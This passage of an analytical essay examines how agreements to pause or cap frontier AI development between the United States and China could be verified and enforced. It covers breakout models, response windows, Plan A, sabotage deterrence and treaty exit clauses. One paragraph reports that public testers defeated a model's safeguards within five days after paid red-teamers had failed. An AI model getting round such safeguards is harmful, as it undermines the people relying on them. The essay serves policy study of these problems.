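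More layers also produce more false alarms. If each layer wrongly reports a breach in 5% of years, three independent layers will produce at least one false alarm in about 14% of years. If a rival has a 10% chance of cheating in a given year, an alarm from at least one layer would be correct only about 41% of the time. If the treaty required alarms from two layers, they would be correct about 88% of the time, but inspectors would detect only half of all breaches. The treaty could allow a closer inspection after one alarm but require two before either side retaliates.

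### Whether AI can become as easy to check as nuclear weapons

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, was more hopeful. Nuclear and AI treaties both have to restrain companies as well as governments, protect secrets, count dual-use items across a whole country and cope with well-resourced cheats. Baker concluded that enough preparation could reduce the foreseeable difficulties of checking large-scale AI development to a level that nuclear arms control has managed successfully. That preparation would include secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and an early, incomplete inspection system that governments could expand quickly if they later wanted to.

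The number of sites to inspect seems manageable. AMC Insights reports that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. The world has about 20 million H100-equivalents, enough for at most 625 sites that could each complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in three months. For runs of 10²⁵ operations, the maximum is 6,250 sites, which could require an inspectorate several times the size of the IAEA's.

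Sceptics doubt that inspectors would know what to look for. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear checks rest on physical measurements, which trained experts can compare with objective standards. For example, Glaser (2024) recounts in *Nuclear Arms Control and Verification* that the sensor at the Soviet missile factory under the INF Treaty was an industrial X-ray machine. The sceptics see no equivalent that could detect a harmful AI system before it does harm. Researchers trying to interpret a model's internal workings cannot yet produce evidence that the whole field would accept.

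The two views conflict less than they appear to, because Baker's argument is strongest for rules about how much chips compute, and the sceptics' for rules about whether a model is dangerous. Chip-hours are a physical quantity, and better instruments should make them easier to measure. But the faster algorithms improve, the less a state can learn about its rival's capabilities by counting chip-hours. Baker and colleagues themselves warn that a perfectly verified rule may still fail to address the risk that led to it.

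Baker also observed in 2023 that states were less willing to accept intrusive checks on AI than on nuclear weapons, because they considered AI a smaller threat. A serious accident could quickly make them more willing, but the technology for checking workloads could not be developed as quickly. Governments can develop it without a treaty, and the United States and China could each test prototypes on their own data centres before deciding whether to let the other inspect any of them.

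## Making an agreement hold as technology advances

If inspectors caught the United States or China breaking an agreement, the other would have to respond itself, for example by resuming its own development or cutting off chips. This threat deters cheating only if the response would come in time and leave the cheater worse off than complying would. Better chips and algorithms shorten the time available to respond, so an agreement that is safe when signed may not be safe two years later.

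### Why states bargain harder over deals that will last

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) divided cooperation into two stages. States first bargain over which deal to adopt, and then have to enforce it.

The enforcement stage depends on how quickly the victim reacts. Suppose a deal is worth 1 a year in total and one state's share is *z*. If that state cheats, its yearly gain is *a* until the rival finds out and responds, which takes *Δ* years. The deal then collapses for good, at a yearly cost of *c*. If the state discounts the future at rate *r*, it will comply when

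*rΔ* ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*)/(*a* − *z*)].

If the benefit is split evenly, the discount rate is 10% and a collapse of the agreement means a loss of 1 a year, the rival has almost seven years to respond when cheating is worth 2 a year. When cheating is worth 20 a year, the rival has about nine months. A state that gets only a fifth of the benefit is more tempted to cheat, which leaves the rival about seven months, so unequal agreements need faster inspections.

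Patience makes a deal easier to enforce, but Fearon's main point was that it also makes the deal harder to reach. If the terms will bind for decades, each side has good reason to hold out for better ones. In the least efficient outcome of one of his examples, leaders who discount the future by 10% a year take one year on average to agree. By the same formula, leaders who discount it by 2% a year take five years on average.

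He used this to explain why the United States did not seek serious arms control in the 1950s. In 1955 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States bargaining power it should not give up for little in return. An American official who expects export controls to keep China short of chips has the same reason to wait. Chinese officials also have a reason to wait if they expect Huawei to catch up, so both sides can delay an agreement at the same time.

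The prediction is less certain than the example suggests. Fearon's model allows only two deals, and he acknowledged that bargaining theory gives no clear answer once states can offer compromises. The historical record is also hard to interpret. Negotiators usually argue more about terms than about cheating, but governments may avoid serious talks on deals they could not enforce. For example, the superpowers spent six years discussing a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on inspections. In 1963 they settled for a ban that left out underground tests, because each side could easily detect an atmospheric test and resume its own.

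A short-term agreement with a renewal date should be easier to reach than a permanent one, because each side has less to lose from poor terms. But the parties have to bargain again at each renewal, and by then the technology may have changed how long each has to respond.

### How the response window shrinks

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a pause in frontier AI between a leader and a follower. Capability runs from 0, when AI can automate the engineering of new models, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower's speed is

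*v* = *a* · exp(*γt*) · *φ* + *δG*.

The first part is the follower's own research. Its speed starts at *a*, grows at rate *γ* as the follower adds compute, and increases by a factor *φ* as better models help with the work. The second part is diffusion, meaning what the follower learns from the leader. Through diffusion, the follower closes a share *δ* of the gap *G* each month until it catches up.

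In the main example, compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so that speed doubles once a year. The follower starts six months behind and closes 10.6% of the gap each month through diffusion, which initially supplies 81% of its progress.

If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, twice its lag, because diffusion slows as the gap closes. If the follower's own research continued at a constant speed, catching up would take ln(1 + *u*)/*δ* months, where *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. A follower that relies heavily on copying can therefore get close quickly but takes a long time to close the rest of the gap.

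Now suppose both countries agree to pause. Neither does capabilities research, so the gap stays the same, but both keep adding compute. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more compute from its first day. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it broke out at the start of the pause, 8.61 months after one year, and 5.74 months after two.

The response window is how long a state has to respond to a breakout before it is too late. Gan counts it from the start of the secret work, so the breakout must be detected within that time. When a follower breaks out, the leader's window is the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. This window can shrink during a pause, so a fixed standard for inspectors can become useless even if no one breaks a rule. For example, inspectors who take ten months to find a breakout are fast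 enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

### When monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth

A shorter window requires more monitoring, and there is a limit to what each country will give up for it. Gan gives each outcome a value. A country gets 2.5 if both pause (*C*), 3.2 if it breaks out and its rival does not respond (*B*), 1.0 if both race (*R*), and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. Gan derives these values by assuming that survival is worth 1 and strategic control another 4. The countries share control equally unless one breaks out and takes all of it. Gan also assumes that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's total, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country.

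Monitoring has an intensity *m*, the average number of times a month that it would expose a breakout in progress. The chance of exposing one within a window of *w* months is 1 − exp(−*mw*). A country caught in time ends up in a race worth 1.0 instead of enjoying a breakout worth 3.2. If each unit of monitoring costs a country *η*, the agreement can hold only when, for both countries,

ln[(*B* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)]/*w* ≤ (*C* − *R*)/*η*.

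The left side is the least monitoring that deters a breakout. The right side is the most monitoring a country will accept before it prefers a race to cooperation. If the two countries differ, the agreement needs enough monitoring to deter the more tempted one, but no more than the less willing one will accept. With *η* set at 27, the window must be at least 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed | Value of cooperating after paying for it | Better than racing (1.0)? |
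|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| **6** | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| **12** | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| **18** | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| **24** | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

Cooperation can last until month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter a breakout after that, but they would cost more than the agreement was worth.

Deterrence takes little monitoring in this model because it does not require much certainty. At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time is enough to make it unattractive. If a government tried one anyway, it would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, over three times the most that either country would pay for. A 32% chance of catching a breakout would do little to reassure a government that fears an irrational or desperate rival.

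The date moves a good deal when the inputs change.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| **No change** | 18.9 |
| **The leader needs two months to restart** | 10.9 |
| **Compute doubles every three months** | 10.9 |
| **Monitoring costs twice as much** | It cannot start |
| **Monitoring costs half as much** | 31.8 |
| **Both countries do the same safety research** | 25.5 |
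| **The follower has as much compute as the leader** | It cannot start |

The 31.8-month figure is the end of the period the model covers. By then, the planned three-year pause is so nearly over that the leader would restart on schedule before a breakout could succeed.

Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation more valuable without making a breakout easier. Gan assumes the follower would otherwise learn about safety at half the leader's rate. In the simulation, a commitment to match the leader cuts the risk of catastrophe during and after a three-year pause by 32%. Applying that cut to the assumed 10% risk raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6 and shortens the required window to 5.44 months. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

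#### What the dates depend on

Gan's numbers illustrate a scenario rather than forecast how long a treaty would last. Gan assumed the values of survival, control and monitoring, and took the six-month lag, the 12-month catch-up time and several risk figures from the AI Futures Project, which based them on judgement. Inspectors in the model never raise false alarms or expose secrets, so the model omits the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman described. Passing the test shows only that cooperation is possible, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium throughout.

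Another assumption is that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In Gan's simulation, a follower that breaks out at the start of a three-year pause overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and reaches the top of the scale first. If only the final result matters, the follower has no reason to break out.

The leader can also cheat, and the main example assumes the follower has 12 months to respond. If that window also shrinks, and 12 months of full-speed progress is enough for a decisive lead, cooperation ends at month 12.4. It ends at the same time for two countries with equal capability and compute.

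China may be closer to the United States than Gan's follower is to the leader. The follower's own research matches what it could do with 1.7% of the leader's compute, while China has about a seventh of the American total. If both countries used their compute equally well, Gan's square-root rule would put Chinese research at about 38% of the American speed. In his results for followers on either side of that figure, cooperation ends at month 2.5 and month 8.0. By this measure, an agreement with China would need cheaper monitoring from the beginning.

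The response also has to be credible. In the main example it is, because restarting is worth 1.0 to the victim and waiting only 0.6. But that example assumes a 40% risk of catastrophe from a race, and the risks in the simulation are much higher. At 80%, the victim would rather wait than join the race, so the threat doesn't deter cheating. Safety research lowers the risk enough to make the threat credible after 6.1 months, and cooperation can then hold only until month 10.4. Convincing governments that a race would be disastrous makes them more willing to sign an agreement, but beyond some point it also makes them less likely to respond to a breach by racing.

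The most useful conclusion, which does not depend on the exact numbers, is that negotiators could limit the growth in compute that shrinks the window during the pause. Gan treats that growth as given. If neither side added compute, this cause of the shrinking window would disappear, but both sides would give up a lot, since the same chips serve ordinary customers. A less demanding option is to tighten the detection standard at each review, or to schedule the restart before the window becomes too short.

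### Plan A's five-year pause

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a much longer pause. It sets out Plan A, a scenario that the group recommends but does not predict, in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two governments reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group calls for a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries would advance slowly together.

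Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explained its enforcement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Governments would use sales records and the size of data centres to find an estimated 98.5% of existing chips. They would move these chips, and send all new ones, to sites that the other side's auditors could inspect. Each side would also put its newest data centres where the other could disable them, so a side that broke the deal would lose much of what it had built. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the authors' estimate that monitoring hardware would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. If that is right, secrecy is a bigger obstacle to monitoring than cost.

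Five years (60 months) is more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. His equation gives a catch-up time of about one month at month 60. But Gan's follower breaks out with its whole research programme, whereas a cheater under Plan A would have only the hidden 1.5% of its chips. By his square-root rule, the cheater would work at about 12% of full speed and need three years of compute growth to make up the difference. Adding three years to Gan's dates for the end of cooperation gives about 55 months for a leader and a follower, and 49 months for equals who each need a 12-month lead. The 49-month figure fits Plan A better, because both countries would train up to the same ceiling.

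On this rough calculation, Plan A would fall about a year short. If inspectors missed 5% of the chips, the 49 months would shrink to 38. But the calculation assumes that the hidden stock grows as fast as everyone else's. If inspectors tracked every new chip, the hidden stock would hardly grow, and the AI Futures Project estimates that the hidden 1.5% would then take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. The plan therefore depends more on controlling chip factories than on finding every old chip.

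Better algorithms could undo this. Plan A pauses at a much higher level than Gan's example, and AI that matches top experts would also speed up a covert project's research. Alexander himself warns that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous model, anyone could hide the necessary computers and the deal would be impossible to check. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the plan would let researchers keep publishing more efficient methods. Another participant replied that the plan includes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress. One of the authors was open to restricting publication but worried that this would make it harder for the public to assess AI risks.

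Alexander also thinks political agreements decay, and cites New START and the Iran deal. The plan is therefore to use the pause quickly, by having expert-level AI work on alignment in secure data centres. If the pause produced no safety research, both sides would end it with more compute but little more knowledge of how to control what they built with it.

### The threat of sabotage

Some strategists would rely on the threat of force instead of a treaty. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter rivals from rushing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage their projects. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival seeking dominance through AI could start with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, physically attack the rival's data centres. Hendrycks,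 Schmidt and Wang think the major powers are already in this position, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

In Gan's example, a 32% chance of stopping a breakout is enough to deter it. If sabotage worked half the time, the victim would need a 64% chance of detecting the breakout in time to sabotage it.

Critics doubt that states could detect the developments that matter, because a state might learn of a rival's breakthrough in training methods only after its effects appeared. Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that any project large enough to matter involves many people and computers, which gives spies many opportunities to gather information. This is plausible for a crash programme but less so for a small team with a much better algorithm.

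Escalation is a more serious worry. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state would attack a nuclear power's data centres, and they find it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough to stop a programme. They add that a hidden cyberattack could make war more likely, since a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that its forces were already compromised. The proposal aims to reduce the danger by having states agree in advance on the steps of escalation and build data centres away from cities. That would limit casualties, but a government whose computers were attacked still would not know whether further attacks would follow.

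The threat also needs a red line. AI improves gradually, without an event as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion, so a rival could cross a vague line in small steps. Hendrycks and his co-authors would draw the line at projects in which AI improves itself with little human involvement, and they argue that deterrence has always tolerated some ambiguity. But developers already use AI for a growing share of their research, so two governments could disagree in good faith about whether a project had crossed the line.

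The threat of sabotage could still strengthen an agreement, because a government considering cheating would have to expect sabotage as well as a resumed race. It could also weaken inspections, since a list of data centres given to inspectors could help saboteurs choose targets. Sabotage seems a poor replacement for an agreement. Saboteurs can destroy chips but not knowledge, so each attack would only delay a project, and a government that expected more attacks would hide its next project better.

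### How an agreement should end

If governments cannot see how a limit will end, they may refuse to sign it or may break it later. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) examines how eight earlier treaties handled this problem. It assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed a cap on training compute, and that no party has the technical means to shut down another's chips.

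| Treaty | How a member can leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **START** | Six months' notice, citing extraordinary events | Later treaties replaced it |
| **Washington Naval Treaty** | Two years' notice after about 14 years, without giving a reason | Japan gave notice, which ended it for everyone |
| **Non-Proliferation Treaty** | Notice, citing extraordinary events | North Korea left, but many members do not recognise its withdrawal |
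| **Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons** | 12 months' notice, but not during an armed conflict | Nobody has left, and no nuclear state has joined |
| **ABM Treaty** | Notice, citing extraordinary events | The United States left in 2002 |
| **Biological Weapons Convention** | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events | Nobody has left, though members have broken it |
| **Paris Agreement on climate** | A year's notice, after the first three years | The United States left, rejoined and gave notice again |
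| **Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer** | Notice, after an initial period | The first treaty organised research, and binding limits came later |

The eight set out what happens when a state wants to leave, but none sets out how the members would recognise that the danger had passed. This omission matters more for AI than for nuclear weapons, because nuclear weapons will remain dangerous, while a limit on AI has large economic costs and research might eventually make it unnecessary.

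Finke therefore compared conditions for relaxing the cap. A good condition should track the real risk, be easy to verify, leave states some freedom to change their minds, and have worked before. He gave the most weight to tracking the real risk and the least to having worked before.

| Condition for raising the cap | How well it tracks risk | How easily parties can verify it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
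| **A fixed date passes** | Poorly | Easily | Developers can prepare to race on that date |
| **AI causes no serious incidents** | Moderately | Easily | Someone could stage incidents, and calm under a cap says little about safety without one |
| **Countries create a joint AI project** | Moderately | Easily | A state that has to take part could block relaxation |
| **Safety research and preparedness improve enough** | Well | Moderately | Experts disagree about what is enough |

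Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who drafted an agreement to halt dangerous AI development, combined several of these conditions. Finke reports that they would require a consensus that alignment methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a joint project under global monitoring.

In theory, the best condition for relaxing a treaty's limits would be a capable model that resists every attempt to make it produce harmful output, but this is also the hardest condition to write down. Finke describes a test in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours on a system and none defeated it on all ten tasks. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people defeated it on all ten within five days. A treaty that had accepted the first result would have relaxed its limits too early.

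He concludes that the parties should set the cap first and the conditions later. A new organisation would have five years to propose the conditions. If the parties could not agree by then, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. Fearon's argument supports keeping the term short because that lowers the stakes of the first negotiation. But a party that wants the cap to end can reject every proposal.

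#### Why four months' notice

Finke would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He imagines a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and begins building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, although the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site was 12 months. Members who gave notice when construction began could train larger models by the time the outsider was ready. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, about 28% had notice periods shorter than four months.

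The right length for the notice period depends on whom the members fear. A short period protects them from outsiders, but a longer one would protect them better from each other, because a state that plans to leave can spend the notice period preparing. If better algorithms allow a smaller data centre to train an equally dangerous model, outsiders can build the data centre faster, and four months may be too long. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. An agreement that included the chip suppliers might meet that condition for some years.

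Open withdrawal is still much safer than a secret breakout, because the other side knows at once and can start preparing without losing time to detection. An agreement that made leaving impossible might push a dissatisfied government to cheat.

### Signs that an agreement is failing

Both governments can get the clearest warning by comparing, at every review, how long a breakout would take with the total time needed for inspectors to find one, leaders to decide what to do, and developers to restart. Drills could measure how long the decision and the restart take. Once the total exceeds the breakout time, the agreement depends on goodwill, even if nobody has cheated.

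Trouble may appear earlier in an agreement's routine work, as it did when New START's commission stopped meeting. Late declarations, postponed inspections and disputes over inspectors' visas could each have an innocent explanation, but a government planning to break out of the agreement would want all three.

If developers release frontier models that fall below the compute threshold, as Anthropic did in 2026, that is a sign that the limit may no longer restrain anything, even if the parties comply with it. A country outside the agreement that starts buying chips in large numbers puts pressure on every member to leave. A member creates the same pressure if it builds more power supply and data-centre space than its declared chips can use, especially as an expiry date approaches.

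A breach that brings no response is harder to interpret. The superpowers had time to argue for years about the illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk. If a government has only six months to respond to a breach and spends five of them deciding whether it is serious, it has one month left to act.
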